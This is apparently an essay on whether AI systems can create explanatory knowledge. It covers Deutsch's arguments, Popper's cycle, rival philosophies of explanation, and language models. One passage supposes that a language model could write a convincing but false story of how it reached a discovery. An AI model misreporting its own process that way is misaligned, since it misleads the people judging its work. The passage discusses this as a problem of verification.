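# Can AI systems create new explanatory knowledge and speed up their own knowledge growth?

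## What explanatory knowledge is and how it differs from prediction

Explanatory knowledge is knowledge of why things are as they are. It accounts for what people observe, usually in terms of things they cannot observe. For example, physicists explain starlight by nuclear reactions in the cores of stars. People can know a great deal without explanatory knowledge, since skills, rules of thumb and forecasts often work well even for someone who doesn't know why.

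Artificial intelligence has made this distinction practically important. AI systems now predict the shapes of proteins, propose molecules, write code and choose experiments, as King recounts in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). Researchers disagree about whether such systems can also create new explanations, and about what would follow if they could. A machine that worked out why some learning methods succeed might use that explanation to build a better learner, and so speed up its own knowledge growth.

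The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, argued in an interview with the writer Sam Harris (*Surviving the Cosmos*, 2016) that anything the laws of nature do not forbid is achievable with the right knowledge. He reasoned that if some feat stayed out of reach whatever anyone knew, that would itself be a regularity in nature, and so a law. Harris objected that two surgeons on an island where everything has the consistency of soft cheese would know how to remove an appendix but be unable to do it. Deutsch granted that time and place impose such limits but denied that they amount to a permanent barrier. Even if one doubts his full claim, explanations matter for the long-term future because many diseases and dangers can be overcome only with explanations that nobody has yet. If only people can create those explanations, the pace of progress depends on how many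 people do the work and how well they do it, but if machines can create them too, it may come to depend on how many computers are running.

### Four statements about winter

Deutsch's favourite example, the seasons, shows how prediction, description, causal claims and explanation differ. A Greek farmer who expects cold weather every January is making a good prediction. A diary of each day's temperature and the height of the noon sun is a description. Suppose the farmer tilts trays of soil at different angles and finds that the soil warms more when sunlight strikes it at a right angle. That supports the causal claim that a low sun makes the ground colder. The farmer still does not know why the sun is low in January. The explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted relative to the plane of its orbit and keeps pointing the same way as the planet goes round, so each hemisphere leans towards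 the sun for half the year and away for the other half.

Philosophers draw the same distinctions with other examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* illustrates mere description with a field guide's account of a bird's appearance, which may be accurate without explaining anything a biologist wants explained. The encyclopedia's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) illustrates a bare causal claim with a randomised trial, which can show that a drug brings about recovery but leave its mechanism unknown. The distinction between bare causal claims and explanations is the least clear. Some philosophers already count "my knee hit the desk and caused the inkwell to tip over" as an explanation, and in everyday life it surely is one.

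The most important distinction for AI is between prediction and explanation. Deutsch (2011) illustrates it in *The Beginning of Infinity* with the cups-and-balls trick. Someone who has seen the trick many times can correctly predict every time that the cups will turn out to be empty, without having begun to explain how the conjurer does it. They can't use this rule of thumb to work out whether the trick would succeed with lighted candles instead of balls, but someone who knew the method could tell at once. Deutsch adds that no prediction is wholly free of explanation. Even the rule about the cups depends on a good deal of background understanding. For example, people understand that they are watching a trick, so they don't conclude that balls under cups generally vanish.

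Statistical forecasts have the same weakness. In his 2009 talk *A new way to explain explanation*, Deutsch compared predicting that a trend will continue, without explaining what drives it, to saying that a wizard did it. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structure, has supplied a database of more than 200 million structures, but it doesn't explain why the protein chains fold as they do. King observes that networks of this sort often predict accurately without the explicit theories that scientists have traditionally wanted. People chose AlphaFold's problem, its training data and its measure of success.

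### Hard to vary

The ancient Greeks explained winter with a myth. Hades, god of the underworld, abducted Persephone, goddess of spring. He released her under a marriage contract, sealed with a magic seed, that compels her to visit him every year. While she is away, her mother Demeter, goddess of the earth, grieves and makes the world cold. The myth gives a testable account of why winter comes, although it is false. If Demeter's grief causes winter, winter must come everywhere at once, so the fact that Australia is warm during the Greek winter refutes the story.

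The myth is testable, but Deutsch faults it for being easy to change. Nothing about winter requires its particular details, such as the marriage contract or the seed. Suppose instead that Persephone escaped, and that each spring she takes revenge by filling the underworld with cold air, which drives warm air up to the surface and makes summer. This version fits the same observations, though it is in many ways the opposite of the original. Norse storytellers explained the seasons with a different god, Freyr, whose fortunes in a war against the cold rise and fall. A believer in the Greek myth who learned that Australia has summer during the Greek winter could have replied that the warmth Demeter banishes from her surroundings goes south.

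Deutsch calls an explanation good when it is hard to vary, meaning that nobody can change its details without spoiling its account of the facts. The tilted-axis explanation of the seasons meets this standard because each part is needed. The heat that a square metre of ground receives from sunlight is proportional to the sine of the sun's angle above the horizon. The axis leans by about 23.4 degrees, so at 50 degrees north the noon sun is about 63 degrees high at midsummer and 17 degrees high at midwinter. Ignoring what the air absorbs, each square metre therefore receives roughly three times as much heat at noon in midsummer as in midwinter. The moon cannot replace the sun in this explanation, since its position in the sky does not repeat once a year, and a sun god's feelings would add nothing to it. If travellers had found winter in both hemispheres at once, defenders of the tilt could not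 have rescued the explanation, because no small change would make a tilted axis cool both hemispheres at the same time.

### Reach

Reach is an idea's power to solve problems beyond those it was created to solve. Astronomers first proposed the tilt of the Earth's axis to account for the way the sun's height changes over the year. Combined with a little knowledge of heat and spinning bodies, the tilt also explained the seasons. Without further change, it explained why the southern seasons run opposite to the northern ones, why the tropics have none, and why the summer sun shines at midnight near the poles.

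Deutsch asks his readers to imagine themselves as Aristarchus of Samos, who argued in the third century BC that the Earth goes round the sun. Aristarchus has no evidence about any place south of Ethiopia or north of Shetland. If he accepts that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons, he is committed to reversed seasons in southern lands he has never heard of. Suppose he amends the theory to say that the tilt causes the seasons in the known world, but that everywhere else they come at the same dates as at home. The amended theory agrees with every observation he has. But if the tilt can fail to cause seasons in the south, he no longer has a reason to think it causes them in Samos. His theory still predicts when the seasons come, but it no longer explains them. The content of an explanation determines its reach, so its author cannot choose where it applies. Deutsch takes this as evidence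 that general theories do not come from extrapolating observations, a view that people who build learning machines have reason to dispute.

### Popper's cycle

If explanations do not come from extrapolation, they must come from somewhere else. Deutsch takes his answer from the philosopher Karl Popper. In an essay reprinted in *Objective Knowledge* (1972), Popper wrote the growth of knowledge as a chain of four terms:

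P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

P₁ is a problem, which for Deutsch means a conflict between ideas. For example, people expected unsupported things to fall and lights to run out of fuel, but the stars appeared to do neither. TT is a tentative theory, a guess at what would remove the conflict. This is the conjecture in "conjecture and criticism". Deutsch says people make such guesses by rearranging, combining and altering ideas they already have. EE is error elimination, in which critics look for faults by argument and, where possible, by experiment. This usually leads to a new problem, P₂.

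Popper also drew the chain with branches, since several people may offer rival theories for one problem, and each theory leads to problems of its own. He proposed to gauge progress by the distance between the old problem and the new one. If the new problem is only the old one restated, the theory has merely shifted it. The Demeter myth makes little progress by this standard. Even if it is revised so that the warmth she banishes goes to Australia, it still doesn't explain why a goddess would do this once a year. The tilt explanation, by contrast, led people to questions they had had no reason to ask before, such as why a spinning body keeps its direction.

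Experiment plays a smaller part in the cycle than school accounts of science suggest. Critics reject most theories without testing them, because the theories are bad explanations. Deutsch (2015), in *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory*, argues that an experiment alone cannot refute an explanatory theory. It can make the theory problematic, but refuting the theory also requires a good rival. For example, when physicists seemed to have measured neutrinos travelling faster than light, nobody found a good explanation that involved new laws of physics, and a badly attached optical cable turned out to explain the result.

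Popper excluded from science any theory whose defenders permanently protect it with untestable patches, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. Deutsch's standard is stricter because it rejects the patched myth even though the patch is testable.

### Rival accounts of explanation

Deutsch does not describe other philosophers neutrally. A reviewer in Physics Today found his book's treatment of twentieth-century philosophy close to caricature. Philosophers in that century developed several careful theories of explanation that do not mention variation.

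Carl Hempel held that explaining an event means deducing it from true premises, including at least one law of nature that the deduction requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an astronomer who deduces the future position of Mars from Newton's laws, the relevant masses, and the planet's present position and velocity. For Hempel, to understand an event is to see from such a deduction that it was to be expected. An explanation is then much the same as a prediction made from a law, an equivalence Deutsch rejects. Hempel's account also has trouble distinguishing laws from accidents. If every member of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 is bald, one can deduce that a particular member is bald, but this does not explain why. An astronomer can also deduce the tilt of the Earth's axis from the height of the midsummer sun, but this does not explain the tilt, because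 the sun's height does not cause it.

Philip Kitcher argued that scientists explain by unifying, which means deriving many different facts from a few reused patterns of argument. The tilt explanation does well by this standard. Kitcher also required the patterns to be stringent, meaning that they restrict what can be put into them. This excludes patterns like "a god wanted it so", which would otherwise seem to unify well because anything can be derived from it. Stringency is close to what Deutsch demands of explanations, though Kitcher arrived at it by a different route.

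James Woodward's test is whether an account answers questions of the form "what if things had been different?" If the tilt in the calculation above were zero, the noon sun at 50 degrees north would stand 40 degrees high all year, and there would be almost no seasons. The myth also answers such questions, for example by implying that two visits a year would bring two winters, but its answers are false because no change to the contract would alter the weather. It therefore fails Woodward's test by getting the dependence wrong. Deutsch's criterion would have let a Greek fault the myth even with no means of discovering that error. Woodward's questions are practical for testing a machine because an experimenter can ask them one at a time and mark the answers.

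### No agreed measure

Deutsch gives no scale for how hard to vary an explanation must be. Counting variants won't provide one, because anyone can write endless variants of any theory, such as one in which the Earth's axis is tilted until the year 3000 and upright from then on. One response is to treat the idea as Occam's razor, the preference for simpler theories. *David Deutsch*, a LessWrong post about his talk, does this, arguing that an account with fewer adjustable parameters is harder to adjust. Deutsch rejects this view with a good counterexample. "Demeter did it" is about as simple as a theory can be, but it fits anything.

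Michael Strevens, another philosopher of explanation, offers something closer to a procedure, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It starts with all the causal influences on an event, then removes or weakens every premise that isn't needed to deduce the event. An explanation of a broken window would keep the rock but omit the exact path of each splinter. Strevens needs a further rule to prevent different causes, such as rocks and sonic booms, from being combined into one, and he relies on fundamental physics to apply it, which is little help with a new theory in a young science.

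Deutsch would probably reply that he does not need precise criteria, as he says in his paper on experimental tests. He considers an explanation bad to the extent that it seems not to account for the facts, seems to conflict with explanations that are otherwise good, or could easily be adapted to account for anything. Not every pair of explanations can be ranked this way, but scientists compare only the theories that someone has thought of, and most problems have at most one good one. They can immediately reject the theory that Earth's axis will straighten up in the year 3000, because it conflicts with what physicists know about spinning bodies.

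This is a reasonable answer for people arguing over two existing theories. It is much less useful for grading a machine's theories by the thousand, or for training a machine to look for good ones, because both jobs need a score. An account may also seem hard to vary only because nobody has tried very hard to vary it. Researchers who test AI therefore have to use proxies, such as whether an idea holds up on new kinds of cases or how experts judge it.

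### Language models and a theory made of primes

A language model is a neural network, which is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. The parameters start out random. The training program feeds the network a stretch of text, cut into words and pieces of words called tokens, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then computes a loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that really came next, so the loss is large when that probability was low. Next, the program computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change with each parameter, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further on ratings of its answers and on practice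 tasks, such as mathematics problems, where a computer can check the result. The first stage of training rewards only prediction, which is part of why Deutsch denies that such systems create explanations and why his critics ask whether a system could predict this well without them.

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) deliberately constructed an account of two puzzling patterns in neural networks that fits the data but explains nothing. In double descent, a network's error on new data falls as researchers give it more parameters, then rises, then falls again. In grokking, a network gets all its training examples right early on but starts getting new examples right only much later, often suddenly. Jeffares and van der Schaar rounded every parameter to a whole number and counted how many were prime. Averaged over ten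 runs, the count tracked performance on new data in both cases, although it made no use of the test answers. They also supplied a mock explanation, in which training favours prime values because of hidden arithmetic symmetries in the data.

The correlation has a simpler explanation. Neither 0 nor 1 is prime, so a network with small parameters has few primes. In the grokking experiment, most parameters start close to zero and grow later in training, while accuracy on new examples is rising. In double descent, the bigger networks also have more parameters to count. If we replaced "prime" with "greater than one", the fit should be about as good, so Deutsch's objection to the marriage contract applies here too. The prime explanation also fails on Woodward's questions. If primes caused the improvement, engineers could improve a network by pushing its parameters towards prime values, which Jeffares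 and van der Schaar call a dead end. Hempel's account has more trouble ruling the explanation out, because "Performance rises with the number of primes" could serve as the general premise of a deduction. To exclude it, he would have to show that it is an accident rather than a law, a distinction he never managed to define.

The same paper gives a less obvious example of a failed explanation. Given a network's parameters and an input, one can calculate every step from input to output, then the loss, the gradient and the exact change to each parameter. At that level of detail, the calculation predicts everything the network will do. It is also true, and changing any digit would make it wrong, so in one sense it is extremely hard to vary. Jeffares and van der Schaar object that it provides no general principle that anyone could use. Deutsch would more likely object that it does not address the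 problem. Double descent was surprising because statisticians expected a model to do worse on new data once it had grown too large for its task, and the calculation does not explain why it does better.

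## Deutsch's argument that today's AI does not create explanations

Deutsch formed his view of AI before anyone had built a modern language model. He set it out in *Creative Blocks*, an essay for the magazine Aeon that the Oxford Martin School (2012) carries in an abridged version, and he developed it in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), a chapter in a book of essays on AI. He does not doubt that machines could create explanations. His claim is that the methods by which engineers have improved AI lead away from that ability. As a list of steps, the argument is roughly this:

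1. Computation is universal. Given enough time and memory, a computer can reproduce whatever a physical object does, including a human brain. So AGI is possible.
2. To be an AGI, a program must think, and thinking means creating explanations by conjecture and criticism.
3. Nobody can specify this ability with a test that says which outputs are right for which inputs.
4. AI developers choose such a test and then design or train a program to do well on it. This narrows the range of ideas the program considers, whereas a thinker needs the whole range to be open.
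5. So better AI of this kind is not progress towards AGI. Somebody must first explain how creativity works.

This section uses "AGI" in Deutsch's sense, to mean a program that can create and understand any explanation. Most AI companies use the term for a system that matches people across cognitive tasks, which could turn out to be different. The summary of his Cambridge talk, *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* (Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence), states the conclusion most bluntly, that AI, as a computer program, is the opposite of AGI.

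Few of the critics below dispute that AGI is possible. They mostly dispute that training a program towards an objective cannot produce it.

### Universal computers

A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch argues that the laws of physics also allow such a machine, with the right program, to reproduce the behaviour of any physical object in as much detail as anyone likes. Brains are physical objects that create explanations, so some program can create them too. The philosopher John Searle had objected that people always compare the mind to the latest technology, such as the steam engine or the telegraph, and that the computer is one more metaphor. Deutsch replies that universality follows from known physics and is not a metaphor. *Why no AGI?* (2015), a post on the blog Conscious Entities, suggests more simply that if the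 brain can create explanations, it seems natural that a machine could too.

The universality of computation implies that a suitable program exists, but not how to find it. It also gives no reason to dismiss language models. In a 2025 interview on the podcast Strange Loop, Deutsch said that human brains, chess engines and language models are all equal as hardware and that only their programs differ. If computation is universal, a mind could run on matrix arithmetic as well as on neurons, and finding out whether one does requires examining the particular program. Some of his followers overlook this. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that draws on Deutsch's work, compares the hope of "minds from matrices" to the old belief that maggots arise from meat, and objects that language models do not share our architecture.

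### What counts as thinking

Deutsch reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create explanatory knowledge, which excludes much of what people do in their heads. He told his podcast hosts that adding 357 to 753 is mindless because the task has a well-defined objective. A gardener, by contrast, has no fixed idea of what the garden should be and keeps guessing at it while working. A machine could therefore match people at every mindless task and be no closer to being an AGI.

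Readers of LessWrong, an online forum that often discusses AI and probability, debated the Aeon essay in the thread *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*. Deutsch had called prediction a tiny component of thinking, but one reader estimated that it makes up 80%, and that the rest is evaluating options and pruning bad ones. Neither had measured this, and their disagreement is partly over terminology. Even if the reader's figure is right, Deutsch can argue that the other 20% is the part that matters.

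The Effective Altruism Forum post applies Deutsch's definition to language models and concludes that they only remix their training text. A critic on the forum replied that the author had given no evidence. The critic also offered to bet against the prediction that such models will never originate an explanatory theory. Someone else pointed out that none had done so yet.

Deutsch holds that people also make their conjectures out of old ideas, so "remixing" old ideas cannot distinguish machines from people. The difference would have to lie in how the program criticises its combinations or why it makes them.

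### The specification argument

Programmers usually begin with a specification, which states what a program must output for each input. In *Creative Blocks*, Deutsch denies that anyone can write such a specification for a program that creates explanations. For a program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, one line is enough: multiply by 1.8 and add 32. A tester who enters 100 and gets 212 knows that the answer is right without needing to know how the program works.

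Deutsch's example is dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from the motions of stars and galaxies. Suppose you ask programmers for a program that produces new explanations of dark matter, and you specify the task by listing the explanations you would accept. If the program later prints one of these, it has not created a new explanation, because you had to create that explanation yourself to write the list. It also wouldn't count if the programmers made a discovery in physics and hid it in the code, since the program was supposed to make the discovery.

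People often define an algorithm by the problem it solves. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by the podcaster Walker, Deutsch said that he is a computer program but not an algorithm in that sense. Pinker, a psychologist, agreed and added that the program might still be an algorithm for carrying out human thought.

One LessWrong reader objected to the dark matter example, arguing that a program doesn't need a list of right answers if it can recognise one. It could generate hypotheses at random, work out what each implies, and discard those that conflict with the data. The reader admitted this would be inefficient but thought speeding it up was ordinary engineering. Another reader compared the plan to a Go program that considers every possible sequence of moves.

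Recognising an answer can be much easier than producing it. A computer can check a new formal proof, so programmers can ask for a valid proof of a statement without already having one. Explanations are harder to check. The LessWrong reader said that an explanation of dark matter need only be consistent with existing data, but a patched version of the Demeter myth is also consistent with the data on the seasons. A program would need an automatic test for good explanations, and Deutsch follows Popper in saying that there is no criterion of truth on which to base one. This is a good reason to think that nobody can fully automate the marking of explanations. But it doesn't rule out that a program trained on something easier to mark might learn to produce them.

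### Chess and the narrowing of thought

Deutsch thinks that training towards a fixed goal is actively harmful, and he uses chess as his example. The possible moves and replies from a position form a finite tree far too big to search in full. Deutsch writes that every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the search more narrowly to branches likely to lead to checkmate or, failing that, a draw. The program's goal never changes, whereas an AGI could decide in mid-game to play for the most interesting continuation instead of a win, or could invent a new game. A chess engine can't have such ideas, because its designers made it good at chess by excluding them.

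ArnoldIT's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) quotes an earlier version of this contrast between a chess grandmaster and a chess program, from Deutsch's Aeon essay. Deutsch says that a grandmaster can explain why sacrificing a knight seemed worthwhile and can write an exciting book about the game, while the program does not even know the objective of chess.

The remark about books is less convincing now, because a language model will readily state the objective of chess and discuss a sacrifice, although its answers may come entirely from books by grandmasters. The point about narrowing is also less clear, because good human players narrow their search as well. A LessWrong reader observed that beginners consider a large variety of moves, most of them terrible, while grandmasters seem to rely more on memory. Ignoring most lines of play does not make a player uncreative. The engine's real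 limitation is that it cannot reconsider its objective.

The chess example doesn't fit language models well. A chess engine can output only legal moves, whereas a language model gives every possible next token some probability, however small, so it could in principle produce any text. Developers train the model towards a fixed goal, low loss, but the finished model does not calculate that loss when it writes, and it can discuss aims that never occurred to its developers. Deutsch could answer that training makes most unusual ideas extremely improbable, and that printing an idea is different from choosing to pursue it. He may be right, but this is a claim about how trained models behave, so it needs evidence from those models and does not follow from the history of chess programs.

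### A disobedient program

If fixed goals are the obstacle, an AGI has to set its own goals. Deutsch grants that a person's quest for understanding is a search through a space of ideas too large to exhaust, but he argues that the objectives of the search are themselves ideas in that space, which the thinker creates and revises along the way. He says every program to date is a TOM, or Totally Obedient Moron, an acronym he borrows from elementary introductions to computing. He wants a DATA, or Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application.

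Disobedience in this sense means being able to reject a goal for reasons of one's own. A program that ignores an instruction because of a bug would not qualify, and presumably neither would a chatbot that refuses certain requests because its developers trained it to. Deutsch admits that this ability is nearly impossible to test. He imagines a school with compulsory disobedience lessons and an end-of-term exam, where not turning up would presumably count as disobedience. He concludes that people who want an AGI will have to give up training programs to meet testable objectives, and he expects that any testing along the way could do harm.

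He also has a moral reason. Because he regards anything that can create explanations as a person, he thinks it would be wrong to build an AGI with a compulsion to play chess, just as it would be to raise a child to be unable to decide how to live. He does not regard present AI as a person, so he thinks giving Siri humiliating tasks does not harm it.

Deutsch's argument gives a developer very little to work with. He says an AGI would have one formal property, which is that nobody could prove from its initial state what it will never think without running it. But Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever halt, so unpredictability is common among programs. Most unpredictable programs are not thinking, so this property would not help a developer recognise an AGI.

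### Abilities that nobody specified

Natural selection is an awkward case for Deutsch because it eventually produced people by favoring organisms that left more descendants, without any specification for explanatory thought. One LessWrong reader doubted that anyone could evolve a program to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a program from a person by conversation. The reader argued that each round of selection needs some way to tell which candidates are closer to passing. Another replied that evolution had already worked once, in producing humans, though passing the test was not the goal.

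The same reader argued that selection can work with partial information. For example, one might evolve a program that is good at guessing whether other programs will halt, even though no program can always predict this correctly. Running a program for a number of steps gives some evidence about whether the guess was right. Deutsch says people's "partial ability to recognize success" won't help them create AGI, but this example suggests that it sometimes might.

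Deutsch accepts that selection produced thought once. He considers repeating the process by letting ape-like AIs evolve in a virtual environment. He objects that, if this succeeded, it would be the most immoral experiment in history, because nobody knows how to do it without creating vast suffering. He does not say it would fail, so he cannot hold as a general principle that selecting for one thing never produces the ability to think.

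Deutsch's own account of how human creativity evolved makes the difficulty worse. He argues that if creativity had evolved because innovation was useful, rapid progress should have followed, but there was almost none for hundreds of thousands of years. He believes it evolved because it allowed people to copy their elders. Someone who sees another person cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling can't reliably copy this without guessing what each action is for. If he is right, pressure to imitate created the ability to explain. Developers train language models to imitate human writing, so a critic can fairly ask why this wouldn't also create that ability.

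Deutsch's views suggest an answer. In the podcast interview, he agreed with one of his hosts, Gustav Söderström of Spotify, that someone who understands the explanation needs only a few examples. Our ancestors had few examples, but a language model has trillions of tokens, so it may be able to imitate by cruder means, much as Deutsch thinks apes copy useful behaviour through inborn tricks without understanding what it is for. This answer is plausible, but it replaces a claim about what training can never do with one about what one kind of training has done, and people can settle that only by examining the models.

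Critics also deny that a theory of creativity has to come before the program. *If you can't program it, you haven't understood it* (2024) takes its title from a test that Deutsch proposed in *The Beginning of Infinity*, where he added that programming creativity will not be difficult once someone understands how it works. Failing to program something may show that you haven't understood it, but succeeding doesn't show that you have, especially if a training program found the parameters. The Effective Altruism Forum critic pointed out that engineers have built AIs that can create language and prove mathematical conjectures, even though we still don't know how humans do either.

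Deutsch suspects that the missing theory may be a single idea, though one of the best ever. He argues that because humans can create explanations and chimpanzees can't, the information for this ability must be in the few differences between their DNA. A reader in the LessWrong thread replied that intelligence might need four components, of which chimpanzees have three. Adding the fourth would then be enough for a chimpanzee, but not for a machine that had none of the others. This reply weakens Deutsch's estimate of how much work remains, but not his claim that something is missing.

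### The attribution problem

Deutsch argues that even if a program printed a good new explanation, that alone would not show that the program created it. The programmers may have built the knowledge in, the training data may have contained it, or the user may have supplied most of it while asking the question. The output could be the same in each case. According to *AGI and The Beginning of Infinity*, a blog post about his book, this is why he denies that the Turing test or any other test of behaviour can identify an AGI.

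Deutsch also objects that the Turing test needs a judge who can already think. Human judges could fill that role by conversing with an AI over the internet while it improves its abilities. Deutsch replies that this assumes a program is closer to being a person the longer it keeps the judge unsure, and he sees no reason to expect that.

The Effective Altruism Forum post is an accidental example of the attribution problem. Its author argues that language models cannot originate ideas. When a reader remarked that the writing seemed heavily assisted by a language model, the author agreed but said the ideas, claims and reasoning were the author's own. That may well be true, but readers cannot confirm it from the text.

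An examiner who reads a brilliant essay likewise can't tell from the text alone whether the student found the argument or a tutor supplied it. Examiners usually consider where else it could have come from and question the student. Similar checks are possible with a program. If nobody had the theory before, neither the data nor the programmers can have supplied it whole, although they may have supplied most of the parts. Users can publish their prompts to show how much they helped. Deutsch is right that a single output is weak evidence, but a good record of its origins can make it much stronger.

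### Deutsch on language models

Deutsch uses language models himself, and said in the 2025 interview that he now writes perhaps twice as fast. He also said that AI will greatly increase the rate of progress, as printing and the internet did, if people use it sanely. He thinks language models are going in a great direction, but one that is "almost the opposite" of the direction of AGI. He described current AI as "obedient optimizers", according to Digital Trends' report on the interview, *The father of quantum computing believes AGI will be a person, not a program*.

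Söderström objected that engineers had more or less copied the biological neuron, and that the resulting systems produce text people struggle to tell from a human's. He argued that the simplest explanation is that these systems do what people do. Deutsch replied that they don't do it at all. People also spend much of their time applying or remembering existing knowledge, so a machine can resemble them in much of what they produce without creating new knowledge.

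The other host, Joel Hellermark, asked what a sign of AGI would be. Deutsch said it would be a book or paper, rather than anything in the machine. The text would explain what general intelligence is, clearly enough that a program with the stated property would be an AGI. Humans would not meet this standard, because nobody has such a theory of human creativity. Yet from what people have done, Deutsch is confident that they are creative.

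### The Berlin exchange

Deutsch soon had to consider what a machine would have to do to create explanations. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was at the Berlin headquarters of the publishing company Axel Springer to collect an award. Telecomlive's *'Would that be enough to convince you'*, citing a Business Insider report, describes how the publisher Mathias Döpfner asked Altman about his favourite book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, and then surprised him by bringing in its author, Deutsch, by live link from Oxford.

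Altman asked Deutsch to imagine that in a few years GPT-8, a future OpenAI model, had figured out quantum gravity, the still missing theory of how gravity works at the quantum scale. The model could also tell the story of how it had done so, what problems it had been thinking about, and why it had decided to work on quantum gravity. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if...* quotes Altman as saying that its output "still just looked like a language model output". Altman asked whether this would count. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports that Deutsch answered, "I think it would, yes."

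Deutsch conceded that something that looks from the outside like a language model could be an AGI, and that a discovery could persuade him of it. But he was agreeing to Altman's whole case, including the story, and did not say that the theory of quantum gravity alone would be enough.

The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes Deutsch as saying that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story", because human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations and not about turning prompts into output. If a physicist at OpenAI had picked the problem, divided it into parts and told the model which attempts looked wrong, the resulting theory might be just as good, but an accurate story would give the physicist much of the credit. The story therefore helps with the attribution problem, and it would also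 show whether the program had chosen its own goal, which is what Deutsch means by disobedience.

A language model trained on many accounts of scientific discovery could write a convincing story of hunches and false starts that had little to do with how it reached the result. Altman's condition is therefore useful only if people can compare the story with a record of what the program did and what instructions it received.

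Windows Central raises a different doubt, that a model could solve quantum gravity without mastering many other subjects. This matters if AGI means matching people across cognitive tasks, but it matters less to Deutsch, who believes that all thinking beings create explanations in fundamentally the same way. For him, one explanation that the model had really created would be evidence that it can create explanations.

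Deutsch's Berlin answer is harder to reconcile with what he told the podcast. He made both remarks in 2025, before the AI results in mathematics of autumn 2026. In one he said that only a theory could be the sign of AGI, but in the other he said that a discovery with a history could be. Perhaps he means that a theory of creativity would let people build an AGI deliberately, and that the discovery would be good evidence that they had built one without knowing how. But then engineers could build an AGI before philosophers had explained creativity, which *Creative Blocks* said they could not do.

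## How evolution and thought create knowledge, and which of them machines resemble

Natural selection produced creative minds without any understanding of creativity, and engineers who built a creative machine without that understanding would be repeating this. Selection also creates knowledge. A swift's genes contain instructions for building wings, which no swift has had to understand. Deutsch counts such instructions as knowledge and says its only known sources are natural selection and human minds. The Theory of Anything, a podcast hosted by Bruce Nielson, calls this the "two sources hypothesis". AI systems that search by trial and error test the hypothesis, because they may create knowledge as evolution does, create it as people do, or only pass on what their programmers knew.

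### Knowledge in genes

Cells copy their genes with occasional errors. If an altered gene causes its carriers to leave more copies of it, the gene becomes more common, whether or not anyone understands why it works. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch imagines an island where the weather, food supply and predators make early April the best time for birds to nest. A mutation makes some birds nest a few days sooner. They take the best sites and raise more chicks, so the mutation spreads. Birds that nest sooner still then have the same advantage, and the date keeps moving until the harm from the cold outweighs the benefit of a better site. All the birds now nest at a worse time than before. Their genes contain accurate knowledge of how to spread through the island's population, but what spreads a gene can differ from what is good for the birds.

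This knowledge is hard to vary in one sense, since most random changes to a well-adapted gene make it work worse. But it doesn't explain anything, so it has little reach. If a warmer climate brings the caterpillars out two weeks early, the birds keep nesting on the old date until selection shifts it. An ornithologist who knows why the date matters can work out a better one immediately. In *Ceilings and Horizons*, an essay on Deutsch's book, adilzeshan adds that genes vary at random, whereas people create their conjectures.

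Deutsch also argues that thought can cross gaps that evolution cannot. Every organism in a line of descent has to survive and reproduce, so evolution cannot pass through a design that kills the organism, however good the next design would have been. But a thinker can work for years with an idea that fails. In 1913 Albert Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated that Einstein's draft theory of gravity accounted for only 18 of the 43 arcseconds per century by which Mercury's orbit departs from Newton's prediction. Einstein kept working on the theory, and by the end of 1915 he had general relativity, which accounts for all 43.

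The contrast isn't absolute, since cells sometimes duplicate a gene, and the spare copy can then change without harm while the original keeps functioning. People also drop most of their broken ideas quickly. The important difference seems to be that a thinker who knows what a draft is for can judge it worth keeping before it works, which selection can't do.

### The wolf and the cat

David Deutsch thinks animals can handle new situations without being creative. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had suggested to him that animals make conjectures too. Patel's example was a cat that has never seen another cat open a door, but climbs onto a countertop and jumps on the door handle. He described this as a theory that turning the handle will open the door, followed by an experiment. Deutsch replied that a wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest has never seen that pattern of trees and has to find a path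 no wolf has taken. It can do this because its genes contain a program that turns whatever it senses into suitable behaviour. Deutsch considers the program far beyond what robotics had achieved, but he denies that running it is creative, because the same program would lead the next wolf to do the same thing in the same circumstances. He thinks the cat is likewise using a program for jumping on branches. People round a campfire who tell a story about a wolf that almost ate them need much less sophisticated programming, but Deutsch considers what they are doing creative.

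Deutsch's reason would also rule out knowledge creation by a deterministic AGI, since two copies of the same program in the same circumstances would do the same thing. Yet in his 2019 chapter, he allows that an AGI could be a deterministic program. He needs the stronger claim that the wolf's genes already contained all the knowledge it uses in the chase. That is plausible for dodging trees but less so for opening doors. Patel found it hard to imagine how a cat's ancestors could have acquired genetic knowledge about metal rods that open wooden panels.

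A cat that opens doors may have learned to do it by accident. In 1898 the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that they could open by pulling a loop or pressing a lever. Their escape times fell gradually over many trials. If a cat had grasped how the latch worked, one would expect a sudden drop. A cat that learns to use door handles this way has no theory of how they work, but it has gained something useful that was neither in its genes nor in anybody's mind.

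Deutsch's best example of what animals lack is a dog caught in a bush. The dog can only shake itself until it comes free, because it has no concept of briefly making matters worse to get out. He grants that dogs could easily have evolved this trick if they had often needed it.

### Campbell and Popper

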